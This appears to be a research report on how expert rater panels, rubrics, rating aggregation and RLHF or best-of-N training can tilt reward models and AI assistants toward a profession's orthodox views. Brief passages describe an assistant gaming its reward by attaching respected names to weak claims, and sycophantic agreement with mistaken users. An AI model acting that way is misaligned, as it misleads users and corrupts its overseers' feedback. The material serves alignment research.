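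Hutchings and Raine prefer groups with several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions, but this does not guarantee more accurate ratings. Researchers in the English programme also compared the ratings of its 16 face-to-face groups with the published evidence, and the two agreed in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Groups made up only of GPs agreed with the evidence more often than mixed groups did. Groups also agreed with it more often when the researchers had given them a literature review, and when it matched what the clinicians already believed. Giving raters a good summary of the trials may help as much as adding another specialty.

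A laboratory can at least find out which way its panel leans. Before the work starts, it can ask candidates for their views on a dozen disputes in their field and compare the answers with a survey of the whole profession. It would need the same information to set quotas for rival schools of thought.

### The name beside the argument

AI assistants often support an answer by naming an authority, such as a medical college, a journal or a well-known economist. The name alone can change an expert's verdict. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) tested this on 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with a PhD. Each economist read the same 15 statements, on subjects such as inequality, free markets and the methods of economics, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5.

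The name attached to each statement was assigned at random. Some economists saw a mainstream source and others saw a less mainstream one, such as Karl Marx in place of Adam Smith. Each name came with the person's discipline, affiliation and one publication. A third group saw no sources. The economists did not know that some of the names were false.

Economists' average agreement was 3.6 when a statement carried a mainstream name. Substituting a less mainstream name lowered it by 0.26 points, and removing the name lowered it by 0.41 points. These drops equal 0.22 and 0.35 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the economists' answers varied. The less mainstream name also cut the share of economists who strongly agreed by 5.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. Agreement fell on 12 of the 15 statements with a less mainstream name and on all 15 with no name.

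Yet the 82% of economists who said that people should reject a claim only because of its substance reacted to the names about as strongly as the others did. Carelessness is not a good explanation either, because the effects were similar whether people spent more or less time on the survey.

The economists agreed less with a statement when it had no name attached than when it had an unpopular one. Dislike of a rival school alone cannot explain this, so Javdani and Chang conclude that the economists also deferred to famous names in general. But participants who saw no names had read a note explaining that the researchers had withheld the sources so that people would judge only the content, and the note itself may have made them more critical.

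Trusting a respected source can also be reasonable. If an economist cannot check a statement, a careful colleague's endorsement is some evidence that it is true. *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized the study for not considering this possibility. A month later, Javdani and Chang (2019) reported three tests of it in *Who Said or What Said?*, a longer version of the study.

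The economists' confidence in their judgments did not change when a statement carried a mainstream name, though it should have risen if such names were simply better evidence. Names affected specialists in a statement's subject as much as everyone else, though specialists should have relied on them less. The effect also varied with the economists' politics, though a name should be equally good evidence for readers of any politics. A less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.36 of a standard deviation among economists who placed themselves on the far right, but by only 0.05 among those on the far left. Political bias would produce this pattern, because the less mainstream sources mostly stood to the left of the mainstream ones.

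The first two tests are weak. A five-point confidence score could miss a small change, and an economist's research field is only a rough guide to expertise on statements this broad. The political test is stronger, but it doesn't quite prove that anyone was irrational. An economist who believes that Marxists have usually been wrong is being consistent when she discounts Marx. Javdani and Chang count her as biased because they apply a strict standard that requires people to weigh a source independently of their earlier beliefs.

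Most of the statements also criticised mainstream economics, because the researchers expected criticism to provoke stronger reactions. A reader might reasonably give such criticism extra weight when it comes from a mainstream economist, who is criticising their own side. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks a similar question about scientists who publish a result that refutes a theory they believe in. If the statements had praised the mainstream, a less mainstream name might have raised agreement instead.

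The sample has limits too. Javdani and Chang estimate very roughly that 15% of the economists they invited took part, and 863 of the 3,288 who started did not finish. They found no sign that the dropouts had skewed the results, but they could not test this for the people who never replied.

The dispute about rationality matters less than it might seem for someone building a panel. Even if every economist gave the names exactly the right weight, a reward model trained on their ratings could learn to score answers higher for including a mainstream name. An assistant could then raise its score by attaching such a name to a weak claim. Developers can test for this by swapping the names in otherwise identical answers.

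More training does not seem to end the habit. In *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds*, Javdani and Chang ran a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in ten countries. According to LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, PhD students showed more than twice as much bias against non-mainstream sources as undergraduates and master's students. They were also the most likely to say they judged arguments only on substance (76%, compared with 55% of undergraduates). The difference in bias may come from the teaching or from the kind of student who goes on to a PhD. Either way, a laboratory that requires its raters to have doctorates could end up with more of this bias.

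### When the claim gives the side away

Experts can also react to the claim itself. In 2000, Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow published an experiment on peer reviewers, the experts who advise journals on which papers to print. They sent 398 reviewers a short report of an invented trial of an appetite suppressant. According to Watts in Times Higher Education, the report had two versions that differed only in the treatment. One described hydroxycitrate, which the researchers presented as an orthodox drug, and the other described homeopathic sulphur. The reviewers believed the report was genuine.

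The researchers received 141 usable forms. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were about three times as high for the orthodox version, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. The median ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 67 for the orthodox version and 57 for the homeopathic one. The versions did not differ significantly on eight more specific scores, including methodology and reliability. It looked to Watts as if the reviewers had failed to find specific faults and followed a gut dislike.

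A reviewer could defend the lower rating by arguing that the unconventional treatment is less plausible. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to The Scientist, Green asked whether there was any rational reason to use that treatment in the first place. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues more generally that plausibility should play an important role in evaluating research. Homeopaths, for example, often dilute their remedies until none of the original substance remains, so such a remedy would need much stronger evidence than an ordinary drug.

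A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the drug has a 30% chance of working before the trial and the homeopathic remedy has a 1% chance. Suppose also that a trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the treatment works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one positive trial, the drug has an 87% chance of working and the remedy has a 14% chance. A reviewer could therefore give both reports the same marks for method and still believe only the one about the drug.

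This defence fits the importance scale less well. The lowest point on that scale was "trivial even if true", so reviewers were meant to judge importance as if the result were true, and a homeopathic remedy that really suppressed appetite would be an astonishing discovery. Reviewers who doubted that the result was plausible might also have given the report a lower score for reliability, although with 141 forms the researchers could have missed a modest drop.

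Garrow was surprised the difference was so small, and thought an orthodox journal would still be quite likely to accept a sound trial of an unconventional treatment. A reward model is more sensitive than a journal's yes-or-no decision, because it learns from small differences between answers. A single preference comparison merges the two judgements, but a laboratory can separate them by asking raters first whether the evidence in an answer supports its claim, and then how likely the claim is to be true given everything else they know.

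Experts' views of a result can also affect how they judge the method. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, summarises an experiment in which J. J. Koehler sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics versions of an invented telepathy study that differed in quality and in whether they found an effect. Both groups rated the study more favourably when its result matched their beliefs, and this tendency may have been stronger among the sceptics. Only about a third of the people on the mailing list replied, but the experiment still gives reason not to treat dissenters as neutral judges.

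Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* describes an experiment with 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of an invented trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Reviewers recommended publication for 97% of the positive reports and 80% of the others. Both versions contained planted errors, and reviewers found about half as many in the positive one, even though the methods sections were identical. An expert rater might likewise check an answer less carefully because it reaches the conclusion they hoped to see.

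### Criteria that settle the question in advance

Raters also need instructions, which can contain a profession's assumptions. Coulter and colleagues describe how panellists in the RAND method weigh risks and benefits by "commonly accepted best clinical practice" for the year in which they meet. This keeps the ratings close to what ordinary doctors can do. But a panel using this standard in 2001, before the trial comparing knee surgery with a sham operation, would have judged the surgery partly by the fact that surgeons accepted it.

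Criteria can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization*, Coulter, Whitley and colleagues (2018) write that the RAND method's main limitation is its narrow definition of appropriateness, which relies heavily on safety, efficacy and effectiveness. That leaves little room for what patients want. Researchers later brought back two panels on back and neck pain for *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, showed them findings on patients' preferences and on costs, and asked them to rate the same treatments again.

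A rubric can fix a panel's assumptions more firmly than general instructions do. Its author settles a point once, and every grader, human or AI, then applies that decision to every answer. Suppose that a user asks what will happen to low-paid workers if their state raises its minimum wage by 20%, and an economist writes this rubric item:

- Explains that raising the minimum wage reduces employment among low-paid workers (+5).

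One answer says the rise will reduce employment, because employers buy less labour when it costs more. It earns five points. Another says that estimates differ, that much depends on which places researchers compare, and that the size of the rise and local wages matter. It earns nothing from this item, although it gives the user a better picture of the research. An economist from a rival school might have given the five points for explaining that such a rise has little effect on jobs, and the second answer would still have earned nothing.

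In the recruitment example, the smaller school's answer still won 22% of the comparisons. If a member of the larger school writes the rubric, the smaller school's answer misses these points every time, because even graders who disagree with the item have to judge whether the answer meets it. High inter-rater reliability would then only mean that the item was easy to apply.

A more neutral version would give points for describing the evidence:

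- States that estimates of the effect on employment differ, and summarises the main findings (+2).
- Gives a reason for the difference, such as the choice of places to compare (+2).
- Relates the evidence to the size of the proposed rise and to local wages (+1).
- Presents either a large loss of jobs or no loss as a settled fact (−3).

The first answer now scores −3 and the second scores 5. An answer can still include a judgment about which estimates are more convincing, as long as it does not present the question as settled.

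The rewrite makes its own assumption, that the dispute is real. If better studies settle the question, these items will penalize accurate answers for being confident. The same wording in a rubric about antibiotics for the common cold would reward false balance from the start. Each item should therefore include a date and a note of the evidence behind it, so that someone can revise it when the evidence changes.

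People who write rubrics may also overestimate how much their profession agrees. In a 2013 study that Javdani and Chang discuss, Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl looked at the views of 51 prominent economists from seven top departments. They found close to full consensus wherever the research literature was large, and no divide between conservatives and liberals. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the economists' views did vary along a political dimension, which was related to their departments. Javdani and Chang found wide disagreement in their own sample, although they had chosen more provocative statements. An economist at a leading department could easily write a one-sided rubric item that no colleague there would object to.

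### What blinding can and cannot hide

Blinding means hiding information that might sway a rater. A laboratory can hide which model wrote an answer, which authorities the answer cites and how other raters scored it.

Other people's scores are the easiest of these to hide. Between the two rounds of the English experiment, clinicians saw how their whole group had rated each scenario. Carpenter and colleagues found that for every point by which a clinician's first rating differed from the group's median, the second moved about 0.3 points back towards it. Some of this movement is chance, because an unusually high or low rating tends to be less extreme the next time. Some may be a response to good arguments, and some may be conformity. If raters discuss their answers, a laboratory should also keep their scores from before the discussion, so that it has a record of how much they originally disagreed.

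Hiding the names of authorities had a limited effect on political disagreement among Javdani and Chang's economists. When the statements carried mainstream names, average agreement was about 0.6 of a standard deviation lower on the far right than on the far left. Less mainstream names widened the gap to about 0.9. Without names, the gap was also about 0.6, because removing the mainstream names lowered agreement by a similar amount across the political range. Removing the less mainstream names therefore eliminated about a third of the disagreement, and the rest came from the economists' reactions to the statements themselves.

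Hiding names also takes away useful information. A citation is often the quickest way to catch an error in a checkable fact, although it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as in the experiment with dermatology physicians. As a compromise, the laboratory could show raters the passage an answer relies on without naming its author or journal, or collect one rating without the names and a second with them. If the second rating is higher, the rater may have checked the source or merely been impressed by it, so the laboratory should ask what changed.

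Wording is harder to hide. One of the 15 statements described intellectual property as "intellectual monopoly", and an economist can guess which side that phrase comes from without seeing the author's name. An editor could replace such phrases before the raters see them, but the raters would then judge the editor's text, while the reward model has to score the assistant's own wording.

Blinding doesn't change who joined the panel or what the rubric rewards. It also can't hide a view that is itself the subject of the answer. Resch, Ernst and Garrow's reviewers read papers from an invented institute in Vienna. The institute was the same in both versions, so hiding it could not have closed the gap. The researchers would have had to hide the word "homeopathic", and then the reviewers would not have known what they were judging.

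## Turning disagreeing expert ratings into one reward

Experts who rate the same work often disagree, even when they take their time. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real occupational tasks, professionals compared pieces of work from their own field without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random.

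A reward model gives each answer a single number, so the laboratory has to combine ratings that disagree. Each method of combining them discards different information. When the raters belong to different schools of thought, the choice of method can determine which school the assistant learns from.

### What each method throws away

One common method is to have several people judge each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. This works well when the minority is mistaken. If two of three pharmacists notice a dangerous dose, nobody needs to keep the third's opinion. But on a contested question, a two-to-one vote produces the same training example as a unanimous one.

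Suppose the evidence supports two answers equally, but 70% of a profession prefers the one from its larger school of thought. If the laboratory trains on every individual choice, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a reward lead of 0.85 points. If it trains on the majority vote of three randomly chosen raters instead, the same answer wins 78% of the votes and its lead grows to 1.29. With five raters per vote, it wins 84% and leads by 1.64. Adding raters to each vote only increases the larger school's advantage here, although more raters would normally mean better data.

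Some laboratories also remove dissenting ratings before combining the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, had three to five people rate how strongly they preferred one answer to another. It kept the three ratings that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than two points. If five raters gave +2, +2, +1, −2 and −2, where a plus sign favours the first answer, the average of all five would be close to zero, which means a tie. Under this rule, the dataset would keep only the three positive ratings and record a clear preference of +2. The rule is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it can also remove those of careful experts from a smaller school of thought.

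When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, a laboratory can average the scores. This assumes that a 4 means the same thing to everyone. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes experts in aesthetic quality whose average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One gave a 1 or a 5 to only 10% of items, and another did so for 81%. Their judgements varied less when they compared items in pairs.

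A rater who uses the whole scale has more influence on an average than one who uses only part of it. If two economists each give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, and a third gives A a 1 and B a 5, then B averages 3.7 and A averages 3.0, although two of the three preferred A. A laboratory can correct for this by rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. But the third economist may have used extreme scores because A contained a serious error, and rescaling would remove some of that information.

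The laboratory can also pool the comparisons by keeping every rater's choice as a separate training example and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers a narrow majority likes best.

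For example, suppose 100 economists compare three answers about raising the minimum wage. One answer predicts job losses, one explains that estimates differ, and one says that employment will not change. Fifty-one economists rank the answers in that order. The other 49 like "estimates differ" best and "job losses" least. In a majority vote on each pair, "job losses" beats each of the other answers by 51 to 49. If the laboratory pools the comparisons instead, "job losses" wins only 51% of its comparisons, while "estimates differ" wins 74.5%, because all 100 economists prefer it to "no change". The reward model therefore ranks "estimates differ" first.

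Pooling probably gives the better result here, but only because someone included the "no change" answer. Without it, "job losses" would win by 51 to 49 under either method. Laboratories usually use a language model to write the answers that raters compare, so the model's tendencies can affect which school's answer wins. Halpern and colleagues note that even adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others.

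Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. If each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent panel and a panel split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences both produce a 50% win rate. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish these cases, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. So it is worth recording who made each choice and asking the same people to judge several related pairs.

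Pooled data can preserve the size of a split between raters, but reward models learn it poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on MultiPref and another public dataset, then tested them on pairs that had divided the annotators. The models favoured one answer about as decisively as they did when the annotators agreed, even if the training data contained every annotator's choice. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes between professional schools. Still, a laboratory shouldn't assume that its reward model will reflect disagreement among its raters. It can instead train the model on soft labels, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as a way to preserve valid disagreement.

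### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied why experts disagree in a field where a bad answer can be fatal. They wrote prompts about ten risks, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or encouraging someone to keep using drugs. The prompts varied in how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 answers.

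Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, boundaries and actionability. They did not know which model had written which answer. They first spent 90 minutes in a calibration session, where they reviewed the scales, rated practice answers and discussed their differences. They then worked alone and produced 8,640 ratings in total.

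The researchers measured inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores provide almost no information about which answers are better. They counted anything below 0.40 as poor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. On these, a typical rating was about 0.60 points from the panel's average. Self-harm and delusions followed at about 0.57 and 0.56, and answers about ADHD had the least disagreement, at 0.46. (The paper's text lists suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, but hallucinations rank marginally first in its figures.) The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant, but only 0.14 points on a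 five-point scale.

These distances are smaller than the ICCs might suggest. An ICC compares the differences between answers with the differences between raters. All the answers came from capable models and most were fairly good, so the psychiatrists had few large differences in quality to agree on. If the researchers had added some terrible answers, the ICC would probably have been higher, even if the psychiatrists had rated the other answers exactly as they did.

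The disagreement about boundaries is harder to dismiss. This factor covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI system and whether it recommends professional help when needed. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2. Rater A gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s, and Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that Rater A rated 4.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook:

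- **Rater A** put safety first, and asked whether an answer could hurt someone. If it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, its boundaries were good enough.
- **Rater B** cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe but cold reply could fail, because the person might close the chat and not try again.
- **Rater C** emphasised cultural context and how little an AI system knows about a user's life. For a high boundaries score, an answer had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional.

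Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies and that further calibration would not reconcile them. That may be right, but the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 starts with "No disclaimer", so Rater C may simply have followed the wording. Its description of a 4 combines a clear statement of the AI's role with advice to seek care. If the rubric had separate scores for the disclaimer and the advice, the psychiatrists might have agreed on what each answer contained. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but readers could have seen from the data that this was the dispute.

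The paper's description of Rater C as the strictest of the three is also doubtful. Rater C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that Rater C saw the most danger. But a 5 on those scales means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content, so unless Rater C misread them, Rater C thought the answers were safer than the other two raters did. Without the boundaries and empathy scores, Rater C's average is 4.0, between Rater B's 3.8 and Rater A's 4.2.

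The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have rated the same answer differently a second time. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it.

Another small study, *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026), found similar disagreement in simulated therapy conversations that included no crisis cases. Eight reviewers, including academics, psychology students and industry practitioners, could keep each reply, choose an alternative that used a different technique, or reject all the options. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

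The much larger HealthBench data suggest that individual strictness usually matters less than it did among the three psychiatrists. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether an answer met a criterion. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. But this doesn't rule out schools of thought. A physician who is strict about one kind of answer and lenient about another looks average overall, and physician and criterion together left 81.8% of the variation unexplained.

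Jafari and colleagues also argue that a larger panel would not resolve the disagreement they found. But it would make the average more stable. Across all eight factors, the ICC was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three, and the standard formula predicts about 0.79 for the average of ten. An ICC of 0.79 would only mean that another ten psychiatrists, recruited the same way, would produce a similar average.

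### What experts say they reward

A laboratory could try to get around the disagreement by asking each expert to write down their criteria, but these may not capture what the expert rewards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how well a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, could predict the scores of nine experts. The experts, three language technology researchers and six people working in the IT industry, had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

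The experts also completed a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for scoring some sample proposals. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights to include this information. When they included only an expert's background, the model predicted the expert's exact score between 20% and 39% of the time, depending on the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one, and improved them by two percentage points for one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%. When the researchers also added the experts' reasoning, predictions for seven of the nine were still less accurate than with background alone.

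Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also point out that the experts completed the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may be rationalisations. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews, which also came after the rating. A simpler explanation is that an eight-billion-parameter model is bad at using written criteria, and a larger model might do better. For some experts, fine-tuning the small model on their past scores worked better than any of the other methods, reaching 46% for one expert.

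Individual experts were not entirely consistent either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact figure means little. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between experts may be ordinary variation in how each one scores. A laboratory can measure this variation by occasionally showing raters an answer they have already judged.

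### Can a divided panel have an orthodoxy?

If experts disagree this much, they may not share an orthodoxy for the assistant to flatter. In that case, the method of combining their ratings determines what the assistant learns. Majority voting favours the largest school of thought. Averaging can favour whoever uses the widest range of scores, and it can produce a compromise that nobody holds. When Rater A gave an answer a 4 for boundaries and Rater C gave it a 2, their average was 3. In the rubric, a 3 means a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still too directive, which neither psychiatrist thought was an accurate description of the answer.

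Averaging also gave Rater C little influence over the boundary ratings. Rater C gave nearly every answer a 2, which lowers all the averages by about the same amount and so rarely changes which answer ranks highest. If a laboratory turned Rater C's scores into preference comparisons, about 85% of the comparisons would be ties between two 2s. The panel's most demanding standard for boundaries would have almost no effect on the reward unless the models wrote more answers that met it.

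These distortions are different from orthodoxy flattery, but a laboratory could have both problems at once, because experts who disagree about one question can share an assumption about another. The three psychiatrists disagreed about disclaimers, but all three listed cognitive behavioural therapy among the approaches they use. They might well all have preferred an answer that recommended it to one that recommended an equally well-supported alternative. The study did not test this, and an ICC can't detect it, because a shared belief makes raters agree whether or not it is true.

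### Measuring the lean

To find a shared preference, a laboratory has to look at which answers win. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a lead of d points into a win rate P, and it also works backwards:

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

Shapira and colleagues measure how much raters favour answers that agree with the user. They take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief and pair each answer that endorses the belief with each answer that corrects it. For each mixed pair, P is the share of raters who prefer the endorsing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average of the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over these pairs.

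Shapira and colleagues did not apply the statistic to professional panels, so this report adapts it to measure agreement with the panel's shared view instead of agreement with the user. P is then the share of raters who prefer the answer that takes the panel's side. The two answers in each pair should differ only in the side they take, and the evidence on each question should be evenly balanced. B should then be zero, and a positive value means the panel leans towards its own view. If the evidence favours the panel's view, some of the lean is warranted deference.

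Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, the reward model will score the agreeing answers higher on average whenever B is positive. Real raters never fit the model exactly, but the result still holds when the errors are moderate. For example, suppose B is 0.85 and all the win rates are between 10% and 90%. The agreeing answers are then certain to score higher on average as long as the reward model's predicted win rates are off by less than about 7.6 percentage points on average.

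Lopsided results have a large effect on B. If a panel prefers the orthodox answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth because that answer contains an obvious blunder, B is slightly negative (−0.09), even though the panel leans towards orthodoxy in the other nine. It is therefore better to calculate B separately for each topic and to check that the pairs are matched. Small panels cause another problem, because a unanimous vote makes the logarithm infinite. With only three raters per pair, a laboratory would have to combine votes from similar pairs before calculating B.

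The benefit of expert knowledge can outweigh this lean. The panel that prefers the orthodox one of two equally supported answers 70% of the time has a lean of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 points. Suppose these experts also pick the correct answer 82% of the time when orthodoxy plays no part, which gives correctness a value of 1.5 points. A correct dissenting answer then leads an incorrect orthodox one by 1.5 − 0.85 = 0.65 points and wins 66% of comparisons.

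Now suppose the experts are slow to recognise the dissenting answer as correct, perhaps because the evidence is newer than their training. If correctness adds only 0.4 points, the dissenting answer trails by 0.45 points and wins just 39% of comparisons, so the reward model would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

The table adds a crowd that has no lean but is not much good at recognising correct answers either. All the numbers are illustrative.

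| Raters | Value of correctness | Lean | Correct answer wins if it is orthodox | Correct answer wins if it dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who recognise the correct answer | 1.5 | 0.85 | 91% | 66% |
| Experts who are slow to recognise it | 0.4 | 0.85 | 78% | 39% |
| Crowd with no lean | 0.3 | 0 | 57% | 57% |

The experts who recognise the correct answer beat the crowd in both columns, despite their lean toward the orthodox view. Even the slow experts do better than the crowd overall if the orthodox view is right on more than about 48% of the questions. But their mistakes are concentrated on the questions where the profession is wrong, and training can increase that lean.

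The example assumes that correctness and orthodoxy have separate effects that add up. But experts who hold the orthodox view will often think the dissenting answer is incorrect, so correctness is likely to affect their ratings least when the orthodox view is wrong. A laboratory can estimate this effect by giving raters questions whose answers have recently become clear and checking how often they choose the correct answer when it contradicts what they were taught.

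A lean of this size is also easy to overlook. If a panel chooses the orthodox answer 70% of the time, two randomly chosen raters will agree on only 58% of the matched pairs, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. A laboratory that saw so little agreement might conclude that its experts had no common view, even though its reward model had learned to score orthodox answers 0.85 points higher.

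## How training enlarges a small lean in the reward

If a panel picks the orthodox one of two equally supported answers 70% of the time, that answer gets a reward lead of 0.85 points, as the previous section showed. An assistant trained on that reward may give the orthodox answer almost every time, rather than about 70% of the time. Shapira and colleagues worked out why while studying agreement with users, and most of their mathematics applies equally to agreement with experts.

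### From a lead in points to a share of answers

Before reinforcement learning, the assistant already gives different answers to the same prompt with different probabilities. The ideal compromise between earning high rewards and staying near that starting point has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the optimisation pressure, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

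Suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, and the untrained assistant gives the orthodox answer 60% of the time and a dissenting one 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With a lead of 0.85 points and a pressure of 1, training multiplies those odds by e^0.85, or 2.34, which raises the orthodox share to 78%. At a pressure of 3, the multiplier is 12.8 and the share is 95%. At a pressure of 5, the multiplier is 70 and the share is 99%. If the panel has no lean, the multiplier is 1 at any pressure, and the share stays at 60%.

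Training also strengthens good judgement, by the same formula. The previous section described two panels with this lean of 0.85 judging a question on which the orthodox view is wrong. One panel recognises the correct answer, so its reward for that answer is 0.65 points higher than for the orthodox one. The other is slow to recognise it, so its reward for the correct answer is 0.45 points lower. The table shows how often the assistant gives the orthodox answer after training on each reward.

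| Pressure | Balanced evidence, no lean | Balanced evidence, lean of 0.85 | Orthodoxy wrong, experts recognise it | Orthodoxy wrong, experts slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 78% | 44% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 18% | 85% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | 5% | 93% |

Heavy training nearly eliminates the profession's mistake with the better panel but makes it nearly universal with the slower one, even though those experts chose the correct answer in 39% of comparisons.

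The first theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove extends beyond this example to any bounded, measurable trait, which in practice means anything a person could score on a scale with fixed ends. The change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and e^(β × reward) among the original answers, divided by the average of e^(β × reward) among those answers. The trait becomes more common when the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with the trait tend to have larger values of e^(β × reward). The theorem applies to siding with the panel as well as to agreeing with the user.

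### How hard laboratories push

Pressures of 1 to 5 are low for published work. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that researchers usually choose penalties equivalent to a pressure of 10 to 100. If two answers are equally likely before training and 80% of raters prefer one of them, a model fully trained at a pressure of 10 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

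Real training rarely gets that far, because it stops early or the model cannot fit the ideal solution exactly. The scale of the reward also matters, because halving every score has the same effect as halving the pressure. A laboratory therefore cannot judge the pressure it is applying from the penalty setting alone.

Even a pressure of 1 does not reproduce the panel's 70/30 split in the example above, because the assistant started at 60% and the two preferences multiply. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the starting model's preferences carry over in this way even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They propose replacing the usual penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory would keep a 70/30 split at 70/30. The simplest version made one small model write gibberish. Another version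 applied the bonus only to text that was reasonably likely under the original model. By the researchers' own measure, it brought two models' preferences 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's.

Slocum and colleagues propose a similar bonus with an adjustable strength. They found it worked best at a middle setting, where the model still favoured the majority more than the raters did. This may be because some disagreement between raters is error, and giving the majority extra weight helps remove it. As with majority voting, the extra weight doesn't help when the raters belong to rival schools.

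Matching the raters' split is an odd target for contested questions. An assistant that firmly predicts job losses to 70% of users and firmly denies them to the other 30% represents the profession accurately but misleads nearly everyone who asks. It will learn to describe the dispute instead only if the reward model scores that answer above both one-sided ones.

### Keeping the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without changing the model. With N = 2, the same assistant, which gives the orthodox answer 60% of the time, produces two orthodox answers 36% of the time, two dissenting answers 16% of the time, and one of each 48% of the time. If the orthodox answer scores higher in half of the mixed pairs, the selected answer is orthodox 60% of the time, as before. If it scores higher in 70% of them, the share rises to about 70%.

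Shapira and colleagues prove that selecting the highest-scoring of N answers multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as common, and a median answer almost disappears. A trait therefore spreads if it is over-represented among the very best-scoring answers.

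Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. If the answers differed only in the side they took, a lead of 0.01 points for the orthodox side would have the same effect as a lead of 0.85, and with N = 4 the selected answer would be orthodox 97% of the time. In practice answers also differ in clarity, detail and accuracy, so a tiny lean changes the selection only when the scores are otherwise close.

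### What the experiments tested

In the experiments described in the first section, Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement with a mistaken user on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and that best-of-N sampling pushed answers toward such agreement. The three models ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no better.

The researchers measured the tilt on one model's answers, and it predicted how a different model's answers drifted in the best-of-N test. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with mistaken users more often than the version before it, although this is a single comparison.

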